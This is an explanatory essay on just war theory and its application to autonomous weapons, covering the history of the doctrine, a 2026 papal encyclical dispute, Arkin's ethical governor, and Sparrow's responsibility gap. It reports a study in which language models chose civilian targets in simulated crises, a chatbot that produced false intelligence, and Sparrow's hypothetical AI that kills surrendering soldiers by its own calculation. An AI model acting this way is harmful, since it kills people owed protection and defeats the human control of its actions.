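# Just war theory applied to autonomous weapons and to preventive attacks on AI projects

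## The rules of just war theory

Just war theory is the body of moral argument about when states may go to war (jus ad bellum) and how they may fight (jus in bello). The rules on how to fight apply to every side, whoever started the war. The theory lies between pacifism, which holds that no war is permissible, and realism, which holds that morality has no bearing on war. Philosophers and governments now use the theory's rules to ask whether armies can justly use weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision, and whether a state may sabotage or bomb another's AI project because the project might lead to catastrophe.

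### From Augustine to Grotius

Parts of the theory are older than Christianity. Cicero set out several of its principles in *On Duties*, according to Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* (2026). The version that shaped European thought begins with Augustine of Hippo (354–430), a bishop who had to reconcile soldiering with the command to turn the other cheek. He reluctantly permitted Christians to fight, observing that the Gospel told soldiers to be content with their pay and did not tell them to throw away their weapons. But he held that the aim of fighting had to be peace, and he condemned the cruelty, vengefulness and lust for power that war brings out. People in Rome still argue over how reluctant he was. On 6 October 2026 the Vatican newspaper ran a front-page article arguing that Augustine had reservations about just war, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican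 media*.

Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274) turned Augustine's scattered remarks into three conditions for a just war, translated in New Advent's *Question 40. War*. The first is legitimate authority. Only a sovereign may wage war, because a private person with a grievance can take it to a court. The second is just cause, which means that the people under attack must deserve it "on account of some fault". The third is right intention, which means that those who fight must aim to advance some good or avoid some evil. A ruler with legitimate authority and a just cause can still make a war unlawful by fighting it out of malice.

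Aquinas's idea of just cause differs from the modern one because it allows war as punishment, which few people would accept now. He quotes Augustine's description of a just war as one that "avenges wrongs", such as a state's refusal to return what it has seized. But Aquinas also requires that the state being attacked be at fault, so its growing strength alone is not a just cause.

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius moved just war theory from theology to law. *On the Law of War and Peace* appeared in 1625, during the Thirty Years' War, when Catholic and Protestant rulers no longer recognised a common religious authority. Grotius based the rules on a natural law that he thought would hold even if God did not exist, and so could bind them all. He still allowed war for defence, to recover property and to punish, but he denied that fear of a neighbour's growing power was a just cause. Because both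 sides in a war usually claim to be in the right and no judge sits above them, he held that a formal war between sovereigns has the same legal effects for both, whichever of them is right.

### The modern criteria

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, gives the usual list of six conditions for going to war:

- Just cause: the war is an attempt to avert the right kind of injury, above all an armed attack.
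- Legitimate authority: the body that fights the war has the standing to do so.
- Right intention: that body is pursuing the just cause and not using it as an excuse for something else.
- Reasonable chance of success: the war is likely enough to achieve its aims.
- Proportionality: the good that the war achieves outweighs the harm that it causes.
- Last resort: no less harmful way of achieving the just cause exists.

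Three more rules govern the fighting. Distinction, which philosophers often call discrimination, permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks whose foreseen but unintended harm, such as the deaths of people living beside a munitions depot, would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Necessity requires the least harmful means that will achieve the military aim.

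Proportionality thus applies both to the war as a whole and to each attack within it. A government deciding whether to resist an invasion weighs all the harm the war will do against the value of repelling the invader. A commander deciding whether to destroy a bridge weighs the deaths the attack will cause against the military advantage of destroying it. A proportionate war can include disproportionate attacks, and many attacks that are each proportionate can add up to a war that was not worth fighting.

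People also confuse proportionality with necessity. Lazar illustrates the difference with an attacker who is trying to kill someone. Killing the attacker would be proportionate, since one life is at stake on each side. But if a blow to the head would end the attack just as well, killing is unnecessary, and the victim may not do it. Proportionality compares an act with doing nothing, while necessity compares it with other ways of dealing with the threat. Lazar thinks these are the only two conditions a war strictly has to meet, since a war that fails some of the others might still be the country's least awful option.

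Decision-makers must judge proportionality and necessity before they know the outcome, so they have to use probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that a threat comes about if nobody acts, *q* the chance that remains after an attack, *H* the harm the threat would do and *C* the expected harm of the attack. Leaving moral weights aside, the attack is proportionate only if (*p* − *q*) × *H* is greater than *C*. Suppose that a threat has a 10% chance of killing 10,000 people, and that a strike would cut the chance to 4% and kill 200. The strike would avert 600 expected deaths and cause 200, so it passes this test. It would still fail the necessity test if an inspection agreement would reduce the chance as much without killing anyone.

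Few philosophers would rely on this sum alone. Most give extra weight to harms that the attacker intends, and many allow people to favour their own country to some degree. Another weakness is that if *H* is large enough, the sum favours attack even when *p* is tiny. This is one reason just war theorists have traditionally required more than a favourable sum to justify striking first.

### Walzer and McMahan

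The most influential modern statement of the theory is *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) by the American political theorist Michael Walzer. It starts from what Walzer calls the legalist paradigm, which treats states much as domestic law treats citizens. Under this paradigm, states have rights to their territory and independence. A state that uses force against another state's rights, or imminently threatens to, commits the crime of aggression. The victim may fight back, other states may help it, and they may punish the aggressor once they have beaten it. Only aggression justifies war. Walzer then loosens the paradigm in several places. For example, he allows intervention against massacres and other "crimes that shock the moral conscience of mankind".

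Walzer combines this with the moral equality of soldiers. Political leaders are responsible for starting an unjust war, but soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill each other and the same duty to spare civilians. Soldiers lose their immunity from attack because they are dangerous to one another, and a conscript in an aggressor's army is as dangerous as one defending against it.

Jeff McMahan, a leading revisionist philosopher, argues in *Killing in War* (2009) and earlier papers that people do not lose their right not to be attacked merely by being dangerous. A guard who draws a gun on a bank robber is dangerous to the robber, but that does not give the robber a right to shoot the guard in self-defence. On McMahan's account, people become liable to attack by being morally responsible for an unjust threat.

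Walzer holds that when a German conscript and a Polish soldier fired at each other in September 1939, neither committed murder, so long as each kept to the rules of fighting. McMahan holds that the Pole had done nothing to lose his right not to be attacked, so the German wronged him by shooting him. On his view, fear or propaganda may excuse the German without making the shooting permissible. McMahan is closer to Aquinas here than Walzer is, because McMahan and Aquinas both make the permission to attack depend on something the target has done.

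The objection that revisionists have found hardest to answer concerns how responsible a person must be to be liable to attack. If the threshold is high, many frightened or deceived conscripts are not liable, and even a country defending itself could hardly fight without killing such people. A low threshold may make voters, taxpayers and arms workers liable, which weakens the protection of civilians. *The ethics of war* (Frowe, 2021) reports "significant disagreement" over how far civilians are liable to attack. Most revisionists still accept, largely for practical reasons, that the law should go on treating soldiers on both sides alike, since every army believes, or says, that its cause is just.

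### Striking first

A preemptive attack is made against an enemy whose attack is imminent, whereas a preventive attack is meant to stop a danger that is not yet imminent. Just war theorists have mostly accepted preemption and rejected prevention, and the argument about striking AI projects is largely about how to distinguish the two.

The classic legal test for preemption comes from a dispute over a British raid. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer that had been carrying supplies to rebels in Canada. Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that even then the force had to stay within what that need required.

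Walzer finds this too strict, because it lets a state do little more than react once an attack is already on its way. He also rejects the old case for preventive war, which was roughly that a balance of power protects everyone's liberty and that fighting early, before a rival tips the balance, takes a smaller toll than fighting late. Walzer replies that power shifts all the time, so states reasoning this way would fight constantly. He adds that preventive war kills people who have not yet done or prepared any harm. He proposes instead a test of sufficient threat with three parts: a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that turns the intent into a positive danger, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk.

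Walzer's example is the Six-Day War. In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai, expelled the United Nations force and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, while President Nasser declared that if war came Egypt would aim to destroy Israel. Israel struck first, on 5 June. Walzer concedes that Nasser might have been content to hold his gains without a war, so the strike probably did not meet Webster's test. He still judges it legitimate. Israel relied on reservists whom it could not keep mobilised for long, while Egypt could leave its regular army in place. Each week of waiting therefore left Israel worse off.

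Walzer's test therefore allows more attacks than Webster's, but it does not allow preventive attacks in general. The attacker needs evidence about the rival's intentions and preparations, not just its growing capability. As the 1967 Six-Day War shows, even a careful observer can still be unsure about those intentions years later.

### Supreme emergency

Walzer also stretches the rules on whom a state may kill. He takes the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill and uses it for a danger so grave and so close that it may override the ban on attacking the innocent. He requires both conditions, so a state may not attack the innocent to avoid a defeat that is close but would not be a catastrophe for humanity, or to avert a terrible danger while it still has time to try something else.

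Late in 1940 Britain decided to aim its bombers at German cities. France had fallen, neither the Soviet Union nor the United States was yet fighting Germany, and bombers were the only weapon with which Britain could hurt Germany directly. They were so inaccurate that whole cities were about the only targets they could be sure of hitting. A British study in 1941 found that only about a third of the attacking aircraft got within five miles of their targets. Walzer argues that a Nazi victory threatened something close to the end of civilised life, and that the decision was defensible while Britain had no other way to resist it. By some point in 1942 Soviet and American power had removed that justification, but most of the bombing came later. Walzer adds that even in the defensible period, the leaders who gave the orders did wrong and had to bear the guilt.

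Critics mainly object that the people in those cities had done nothing to lose their right to life, and that a danger to others, however large, does not change that. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held the absolutist view that killing the innocent on purpose is murder whatever it prevents. Defenders of the exception can appeal to a "lesser evil" justification, in which the victims' rights are overridden but not lost, so an act can wrong them and still be permissible. Lazar (2016) observes in *Notes to War* that philosophers have come to give this idea a larger role in the ethics of war. The practical worry remains that the government claiming the emergency also judges whether it exists, and does so while frightened and short of information.

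### The rules of fighting become law

In the year Walzer's book came out, diplomats wrote the traditional rules of fighting into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on the conduct of war between states. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment, so a factory can qualify one month and not the next. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires an attacker to presume that they are.

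Article 51 also contains the proportionality rule, which prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Because the rule concerns expected harm and advantage, lawyers judge commanders on what they could reasonably have known, not on how the attack turned out. The rule gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage, so whether the harm is "excessive" is a matter of judgement.

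Article 57, the rule on precautions, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. These duties apply throughout the attack, which matters for autonomous weapons.

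The Protocol matches Walzer's view on the equality of soldiers, since its preamble applies the rules regardless of the causes for which the parties fight. Unlike Walzer, it allows no exception to the ban on attacking civilians in a supreme emergency. The United States signed the treaty but has never ratified it, although it accepts many of these rules as customary law.

### The dispute over "outdated"

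In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV appeared to abandon just war theory, which the Catholic Church had done most to build. In paragraph 192 of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), a formal teaching document mostly about AI, he wrote that the theory has "all too often been used to justify any kind of war" and is "now outdated". In the same sentence he kept "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". A footnote cites his predecessor Francis, who warned that loose readings of that right lead some people to defend even "preventive" attacks.

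Readers immediately disagreed about what the sentence meant. In *Pope Leo just war theory is outdated*, Zokovitch (2026), a former director of the Catholic peace organisation Pax Christi USA, took it to mean that no war today can be just. InfoVaticana's *Cope invents a quotation from Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) gives a different translation, in which the Pope speaks of "the overcoming of" the theory, and objects that the Pope never wrote that there is no just war.

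Several Catholic scholars of just war think the disagreement is partly about the word "war". Gregory Reichberg, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, told Katolsk.no (2026) that the Pope is rejecting the "war of choice", the nineteenth-century idea that a state may use force to settle a dispute when it believes another has violated its rights. When Reichberg once called Ukraine's resistance to Russia a just defensive war, an archbishop corrected him: "That's not war, that's defense." Edward Feser, another Catholic philosopher, reads the paragraph similarly in a passage that appears in Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?*. He thinks the principles still stand, but that using them to permit force beyond strict defence is outdated.

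The text supports this reading well. The encyclical objects to autonomous weapons because they make war easier and so violate the principle of last resort, and it insists that target selection must not confuse combatants with non-combatants. On 6 June, less than two weeks after publishing it, Leo told reporters that "the criteria for a just war are not present" in Iran, where the United States and Israel had begun a war in February. Word on Fire further argues that if the theory has gone, it is unclear how anyone could make decisions about force except by calculating results or without any ethics at all.

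The scholars' case is weaker against the charge that governments abuse just war theory. The moral theologian Winright (2026), in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*, borrows the Jesuit John Courtney Murray's reply that the Ten Commandments do not lose their force because people break them. But the Pope's allies also object that the rules themselves are too loose. Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington called them "a very elastic set of criteria that can easily be manipulated by governments", in Catholic News Service's *Cardinals describe candid discussions on war, synodality at Pope Leo's consistory*. A rule so loose that an aggressor can sincerely claim to obey it has a different fault from a clear rule that aggressors ignore. Winright wants the criteria taught and applied more strictly. McElroy would rather drop the term "just war", because "basically no war is just", though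 he grants that military force is sometimes legitimate.

The cardinals discussed the matter in Rome on 26 and 27 June 2026. Kurian's *From aggression to response to aggression* (2026) reports that some suggested speaking of "a right to a proportionate defense". Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrinal office, said that leaders try to justify preventive wars by citing "unproven preparatory actions", according to Catholic Culture's *DDF prefect condemns just-war justifications for preventive wars*. His complaint applies to the second part of Walzer's test, since active preparation can justify a first strike only if the attacker can show that the preparation is real.

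According to Mathis's *Is the Catholic Church’s just-war theory obsolete?* (2026), the Church was still reviewing the doctrine in November, and commentators were talking of a "successor theory". Any successor will need its own criteria. Winright and four co-authors write in The Tablet's *Just war in the age of AI* (2026) that people who declare the theory outdated must still ask when self-defence permits armed force.

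## Can autonomous weapons obey the rules of fighting?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. The rules of fighting bind people rather than machines, and a commander who uses such a weapon obeys them only if its behaviour stays within them. Under the rule of distinction, the weapon must spare civilians, as well as soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Under the rule of proportionality, either a person must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage before launch or software must do so afterwards.

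How hard it is for an autonomous weapon to obey the rules of fighting depends on where it operates. A system that shoots down missiles over the open sea will rarely come near a civilian, while one that hunts individual fighters in a town will constantly be near civilians.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin expects armies to use autonomous robots in future wars, and he wants engineers to build the law into them. Just Security's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, a synopsis of his 2009 book of the same name, describes an "ethical governor" that reviews each action before the robot carries it out. The process has four steps:

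1. Before the mission, people turn the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement into constraints that a computer can apply. Some constraints forbid an act, such as firing at a hospital. Others require one, such as destroying a certain kind of enemy vehicle.
2. During the mission, the robot's ordinary control software identifies a possible target and proposes to fire.
3. The governor checks the proposal against the constraints. It blocks the shot if any prohibition applies, and also if no order requires the shot, so holding fire is the default.
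4. If the shot passes, the governor estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and firing position, and picks the option that would do the job with the least harm. If even that harm is too great for a target of that value, the robot does not fire.

Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype of the governor and ran it in simulation. In one test, modelled on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, the governor stopped a drone from firing on enemy fighters who had gathered in a cemetery for a funeral.

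Arkin claims that robots like this could behave better than soldiers. Dakota Digital Academy's *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* supports his claim by arguing that robots feel no fear, hunger, fatigue or anger over the death of a friend. Robots also have no lives of their own to protect. A soldier who sees a stranger reach under a coat may have to shoot or risk dying, but a robot can wait because it risks only being damaged. The robot would have this advantage even if it saw no better than the soldier, though the advantage shrinks when the robot is guarding people who will die if it waits too long.

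### Sharkey's reply

The British computer scientist Noel Sharkey replied in a 2010 paper, *Saying "No!" to Lethal Autonomous Targeting*, that the governor would lack the information it needs. A camera can detect a human shape and perhaps a rifle, but not whether that person is a civilian. The law defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, which gives programmers no positive description to encode. When fighters wear no uniform, soldiers rely on context and common sense. Surrender is hard to recognise for the same reason. People surrender in many ways, some of them improvised, and a machine would have to work out what a frightened person intends.

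Sharkey objects to the fourth step on the grounds that proportionality is a judgement rather than a measurement. Software may estimate that a strike will kill three bystanders, but the law does not specify how many deaths a given target justifies, so somebody has to choose a number and enter it.

Better sensors and software could weaken the objection about recognising civilians, but they cannot remove the one about proportionality, because there is no correct number to measure or calculate. A commander could set a limit on civilian harm before launch, but the value of a target can change afterwards. Destroying a bridge may justify some civilian deaths in the morning, when enemy tanks are about to cross it, but none in the afternoon, when the tanks have taken another road. The longer a weapon operates after launch, the less reliably the commander's judgement applies to the attack it makes.

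In Schieman's account, Arkin answers that robots need only behave better than soldiers do now, not perfectly, and cites a US Army mental health survey of soldiers who had served in Iraq, which found permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture. Arkin also proposes using robots for narrow tasks alongside soldiers, and has supported a moratorium until they can meet his standard. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to autonomous weapons on other grounds, but grants in *Robots and Respect* that the case for using them in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually admitted.

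If Arkin's standard is right, the dispute is about whether robots or soldiers make mistakes more often at each task. Average error rates could still be misleading, because soldiers mostly make their mistakes separately, while a thousand robots running the same software will all make the same mistake in the same circumstances until somebody notices and fixes it.

### Language models in a simulated war

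Arkin and Sharkey wrote before anyone thought of giving military decisions to language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in 90 crisis simulations set in three regions of the world. The models acted for rival nations over many turns. Drinkall recorded how often they chose civilian targets and how often they chose "dual-use" ones, which serve both civilians and the military. He also used a casualty score adapted from military doctrine to measure how much civilian harm the models accepted.

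All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates ranging from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more harm later in the crisis, with the average casualty score rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

Sharkey predicted that machines would mistake civilians for soldiers. This simulation ran on text, so the models had no images to misread, and their failures were bad choices. A governor like Arkin's, set to reject every action that the simulation classed as a strike on a civilian object, would have blocked all of those strikes. The results are therefore good evidence against letting an unmodified language model choose targets, but weaker evidence against a weapon with a separate legal check. On a real battlefield, however, the governor would not be told which objects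 are civilian, so Sharkey's objection would still apply.

Drinkall presents the study as a proof of concept and does not claim to predict how versions of the tested models adapted for military use would behave. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The study compares them with one another, not with human officers, so it cannot show whether they would meet Arkin's standard.

### Autonomous killings in Ukraine

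In June 2026 New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a Ukrainian test from two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones flew to the front near Chasiv Yar, cut their communications links and entered what their developers called "Terminator mode", in which they searched for targets and attacked without human input. Piloted drones that flew over afterwards found a couple of dead Russian soldiers. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a drone company and so has an interest in telling it. Ukraine has not confirmed the test and officially says it fields no such weapons.

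Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, quotes Kokhanovskyy's description of the method: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If that is accurate, the drones did not distinguish soldiers from civilians, and the people who launched them did so in advance by choosing an area where they expected to find only enemy soldiers. That could be lawful on a stretch of front that civilians have left, much as shelling a trench can be. But drones used this way would also kill a soldier trying to surrender, or a civilian who wandered in after the launch.

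The evidence is better for a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Investigators quoted by the New York Times found that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that the group of about six was not transmitting radio signals, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). The drones contained small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian experts said they could read the code, which showed what kinds of target the drone could recognise. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The evidence that it was autonomous therefore comes partly from similar drones and from officials of a country at war with Russia.

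The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators sent the drone to a particular gas station, where its software was meant to pick out the propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching them. The deaths therefore came from a navigation failure, which could also happen to a human pilot, and not from software mistaking a person for a tank. The clearer legal problem is that recognising a propane tank does not establish that a gas station is a military objective at that moment. The operators had to settle that before launch and consider who might be standing nearby.

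No error rate is available for either case, and neither is known to have involved anything like Arkin's governor, so they do not refute his claim about what a well-designed robot could do. But they are a reason to doubt that armies will wait for such a design. The Ukrainian drones reportedly attacked whatever they found in an area, and the Russian ones looked for a type of object. Both tasks are much easier to program than compliance with the law.

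### Software that proposes targets

Armies also use AI in decision-support systems, software that proposes targets or attacks for a human to approve. The best-known example is Lavender. The Israeli journalist Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an article in the magazine +972, that Israel's army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants whom the army could kill. Fortune (2024) reports that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many supposed characteristics of a militant they had, and that its list at one point included as many as 37,000 people. An earlier +972 report, from 2023, described Habsora, or the Gospel, which proposes buildings to bomb. A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

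The account of Lavender comes from unnamed intelligence officers, and Fortune could not verify it. Israel's military disputes it. *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, in International Business Times UK, quotes the military as saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". The AI Incident Database quotes the military's statement that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. But Nover points out in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists, and in November 2023 it had acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". The disagreement is therefore mainly about what the software did and how carefully people checked its output.

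According to the officers, the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. If that means 10% of the 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them were not militants. The figure can hardly mean 10% of all civilians, since Gaza has over two million people and the list would then have been several times longer. The 3,700 were wrongly listed, not necessarily killed, and whether they were in danger depended on the human check.

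Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes one officer as saying he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that the person was male. At that speed one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The check would also catch very few of the errors. If one in ten of the people wrongly listed were women, for example, confirming sex would remove 370 wrong names and leave 3,330. To find the rest, an officer would have to look at the evidence that each man was a fighter, as the army's own rules reportedly require. If the officers' account is right, the army broke the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets, even though a human approved every strike.

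A human check in the spring of 2026 came late but was more useful than that of the officer with 20 seconds per target, who mostly confirmed a detail that had little to do with the evidence. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to write this up in the standard format for intelligence reports. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

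In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, published in The Intercept, Biddle (2026) writes that the episode could have led to human extinction. The CNN reporting he relies on supports a weaker claim. Four people described preparations to intercept a ship, but only two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board it. One source said the episode "almost started a war". Nobody fired, and no autonomous weapon was involved.

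According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the United States also used AI to select targets on a large scale for the first time in its war with Iran. A missile strike on an Iranian school in late February killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators reportedly blamed an overlooked note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not share information. The strike shows that a person may know a target is civilian without that knowledge reaching those who approve the attack. Choosing targets faster could make this problem worse if it leaves people less time to look for information missing from the database. The strike is poor evidence that AI confuses schools with military sites, because neither of the reported causes was an error by an AI model.

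### The duty to spare soldiers

So far the question has been whether armies may use these weapons. The American philosopher Bradley Strawser argues in *Moral Predators* (2010) that they are sometimes obliged to use unmanned ones. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who orders people to pursue a good aim must not expose them to a risk of death that does nothing to achieve it. Strawser calls this the principle of unnecessary risk.
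2. A state fighting a just war orders its soldiers to pursue a good aim.
3. For some missions, unmanned aircraft would achieve the aim as well as manned ones, with less risk to soldiers and no extra injustice to anyone else.
4. For those missions, the state ought to use unmanned aircraft.

Strawser thinks armies have a duty to use drones for the same reason they should use a good bomb-disposal robot instead of sending a soldier to do the job by hand. He limits this duty to states that are fighting justly, because an aggressor should protect its soldiers by ending the war.

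Strawser was defending remotely piloted aircraft. Extending his argument to autonomous weapons requires showing that removing the pilot's decision makes soldiers safer still. Removing it adds little safety for a pilot who already works on another continent. In Ukraine, though, many drone pilots work close enough to the front for the enemy to kill them. Jamming can also cut the link to a piloted drone, and then the alternative to an autonomous weapon may be sending in troops.

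The third premise is harder to satisfy. If an autonomous weapon kills more civilians than a piloted one would, using it moves risk from soldiers to people who have done nothing to become liable to attack, and the principle of unnecessary risk does not require that. The extended argument therefore works only for tasks in which autonomous weapons spare civilians at least as well as the alternatives do, which the argument itself cannot establish.

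### Whether safer wars would be more common

Critics reply that a government that can fight without losing soldiers will fight more often, because soldiers' deaths give voters a reason to oppose a bad war. Pope Leo makes a version of this objection when he says that autonomous weapons make war easier.

This objection applies to more than autonomous weapons. Body armour, field hospitals and long-range missiles also reduce the losses of the side that has them, and few people think armies should give them up. Keeping soldiers in danger also uses their lives as a means of disciplining politicians. The critics' best answer is that the difference in degree matters, because body armour saves some soldiers while a fully robotic force might put none at risk.

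The objection also belongs to jus ad bellum, so it does not show that an autonomous weapon breaks the rules of fighting. A weapon could spare every civilian it met and still make a government more willing to start an unjust war. A weapon without that effect could still be very bad at telling soldiers from civilians.

Suppose a war would save 4,000 lives but kill 1,000 of a country's own soldiers and 5,000 foreign civilians. If every life counts equally, the war is disproportionate. Replacing the soldiers with robots would reduce the deaths to 5,000, so the war would still be disproportionate, but a government that worried only about its own casualties would be more tempted to fight because it would expect none. Now suppose the war would save 5,500 lives. It would be disproportionate with soldiers but proportionate with robots, so under just war theory the threshold for going to war should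 be lower here. Intervention to stop a massacre might be an example.

Whether making war easier to wage would do more harm than good depends on which additional wars governments would choose to fight, and there is little direct evidence on that. The legal scholars Anderson and Waxman reject a sweeping treaty ban partly because it would give up the humanitarian benefits that the precision of some systems could bring. Small Wars Journal describes a different danger, in which one side's swarms attack without human approval, the other side automates its defences in response, and fighting escalates before anyone can stop it. This could happen even if no government wanted a war.

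## Responsibility, dignity and human control

Better sensors and software would weaken many of the objections to how autonomous weapons choose their targets. Two objections would remain even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than any soldier. The first is that nobody could fairly be held responsible when a machine wrongly kills someone. The second is that letting a machine choose whom to kill violates human dignity, even when the victim is a legitimate target.

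### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI knows the soldiers are surrendering and kills them anyway, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but it is unclear whom to try here. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

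1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for them. They may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and a weapon that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot fairly answer for them either, because the weapon chose the target.
4. The machine cannot answer for them, because responsibility requires that punishment be possible, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished.
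5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate.
6. Armies may therefore not use such weapons.

Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. Sparrow defends the first premise by saying that respect even for our enemies requires someone to accept responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who did it and why. Without someone to prosecute, the laws of war would also lose much of their force. He accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that would routinely cause such deaths.

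Sparrow compares advanced autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Child soldiers make their own decisions, so the officer who sends them into battle does not fully control what happens. But they do not understand the moral significance of killing well enough to bear full responsibility for it. Sparrow thinks the weapons would likewise act too independently for their commanders to be responsible for what they do, without understanding enough about morality to be responsible themselves.

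### Replies to Sparrow

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) think the comparison with child soldiers counts against Sparrow. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group from northern Uganda, abducted children and forced them to fight. Its leader, Joseph Kony, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Adults who give weapons to people who lack the judgement to use them are at least negligent, and so are officers who launch a robot they know lacks that judgement.

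When a commander has taken every reasonable precaution, Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for some of the deaths that follow. They argue that this is already true of ordinary engineering. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a well-built bridge, people may die without anyone having done wrong. They judge the weapon by whether it distributes risk fairly, which they take to require that civilians face a lower risk of wrongful death than they would from an all-human army, and that this risk be as low as the technology allows.

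Simpson and Müller do not think that reducing total deaths is enough to make a risk fair. Suppose that 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so about 40 will die. One policy would reduce the expected deaths to 11, but only by raising the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000. Those people could object that others were gaining at their expense. Another policy would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for the rest, leaving 10 expected deaths. The benefits would be unequal, but nobody would be worse off. Simpson and Müller think that using robots that meet their conditions would be like the second policy, because the attacker's soldiers would face no risk and the civilians would face less than before.

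Sparrow's best answer is in *Robots and Respect*, where he discusses a similar argument based on civilians' consent. He argues that civilians who would rather face robots than badly trained 19-year-olds with guns are choosing between two dangers that others have imposed on them, so their preference does not justify either. He also denies that an army can excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten fighters by pointing out that other armies kill three. This answer works well against an aggressor, which has no right to endanger those civilians, but it is weaker against a state fighting a just war, because just war theory permits that state to impose some unintended risk on civilians. Another reply is that the bridge comparison suits a malfunction better than Sparrow's own example, in which the machine kills prisoners on purpose.

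Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept that someone must answer for every wrongful death, but think that a person can volunteer to do so. Before anyone deploys autonomous weapons, a president or general would publicly accept the blame for whatever the weapons do. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility and compare it to a ship's captain accepting blame for the actions of junior officers. The arrangement would encourage caution, since a leader who expected atrocities would refuse to accept the blame, and the army could not use the weapons unless someone accepted it.

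Sparrow could reply that agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy. A court that jails a volunteer in a murderer's place has not punished the murderer. The proposal therefore works better for deciding who owes compensation than for deciding who is guilty. It also adds little where blame seems most deserved, because a general who launches a weapon despite good evidence that it will kill prisoners is reckless even without agreeing to take the blame.

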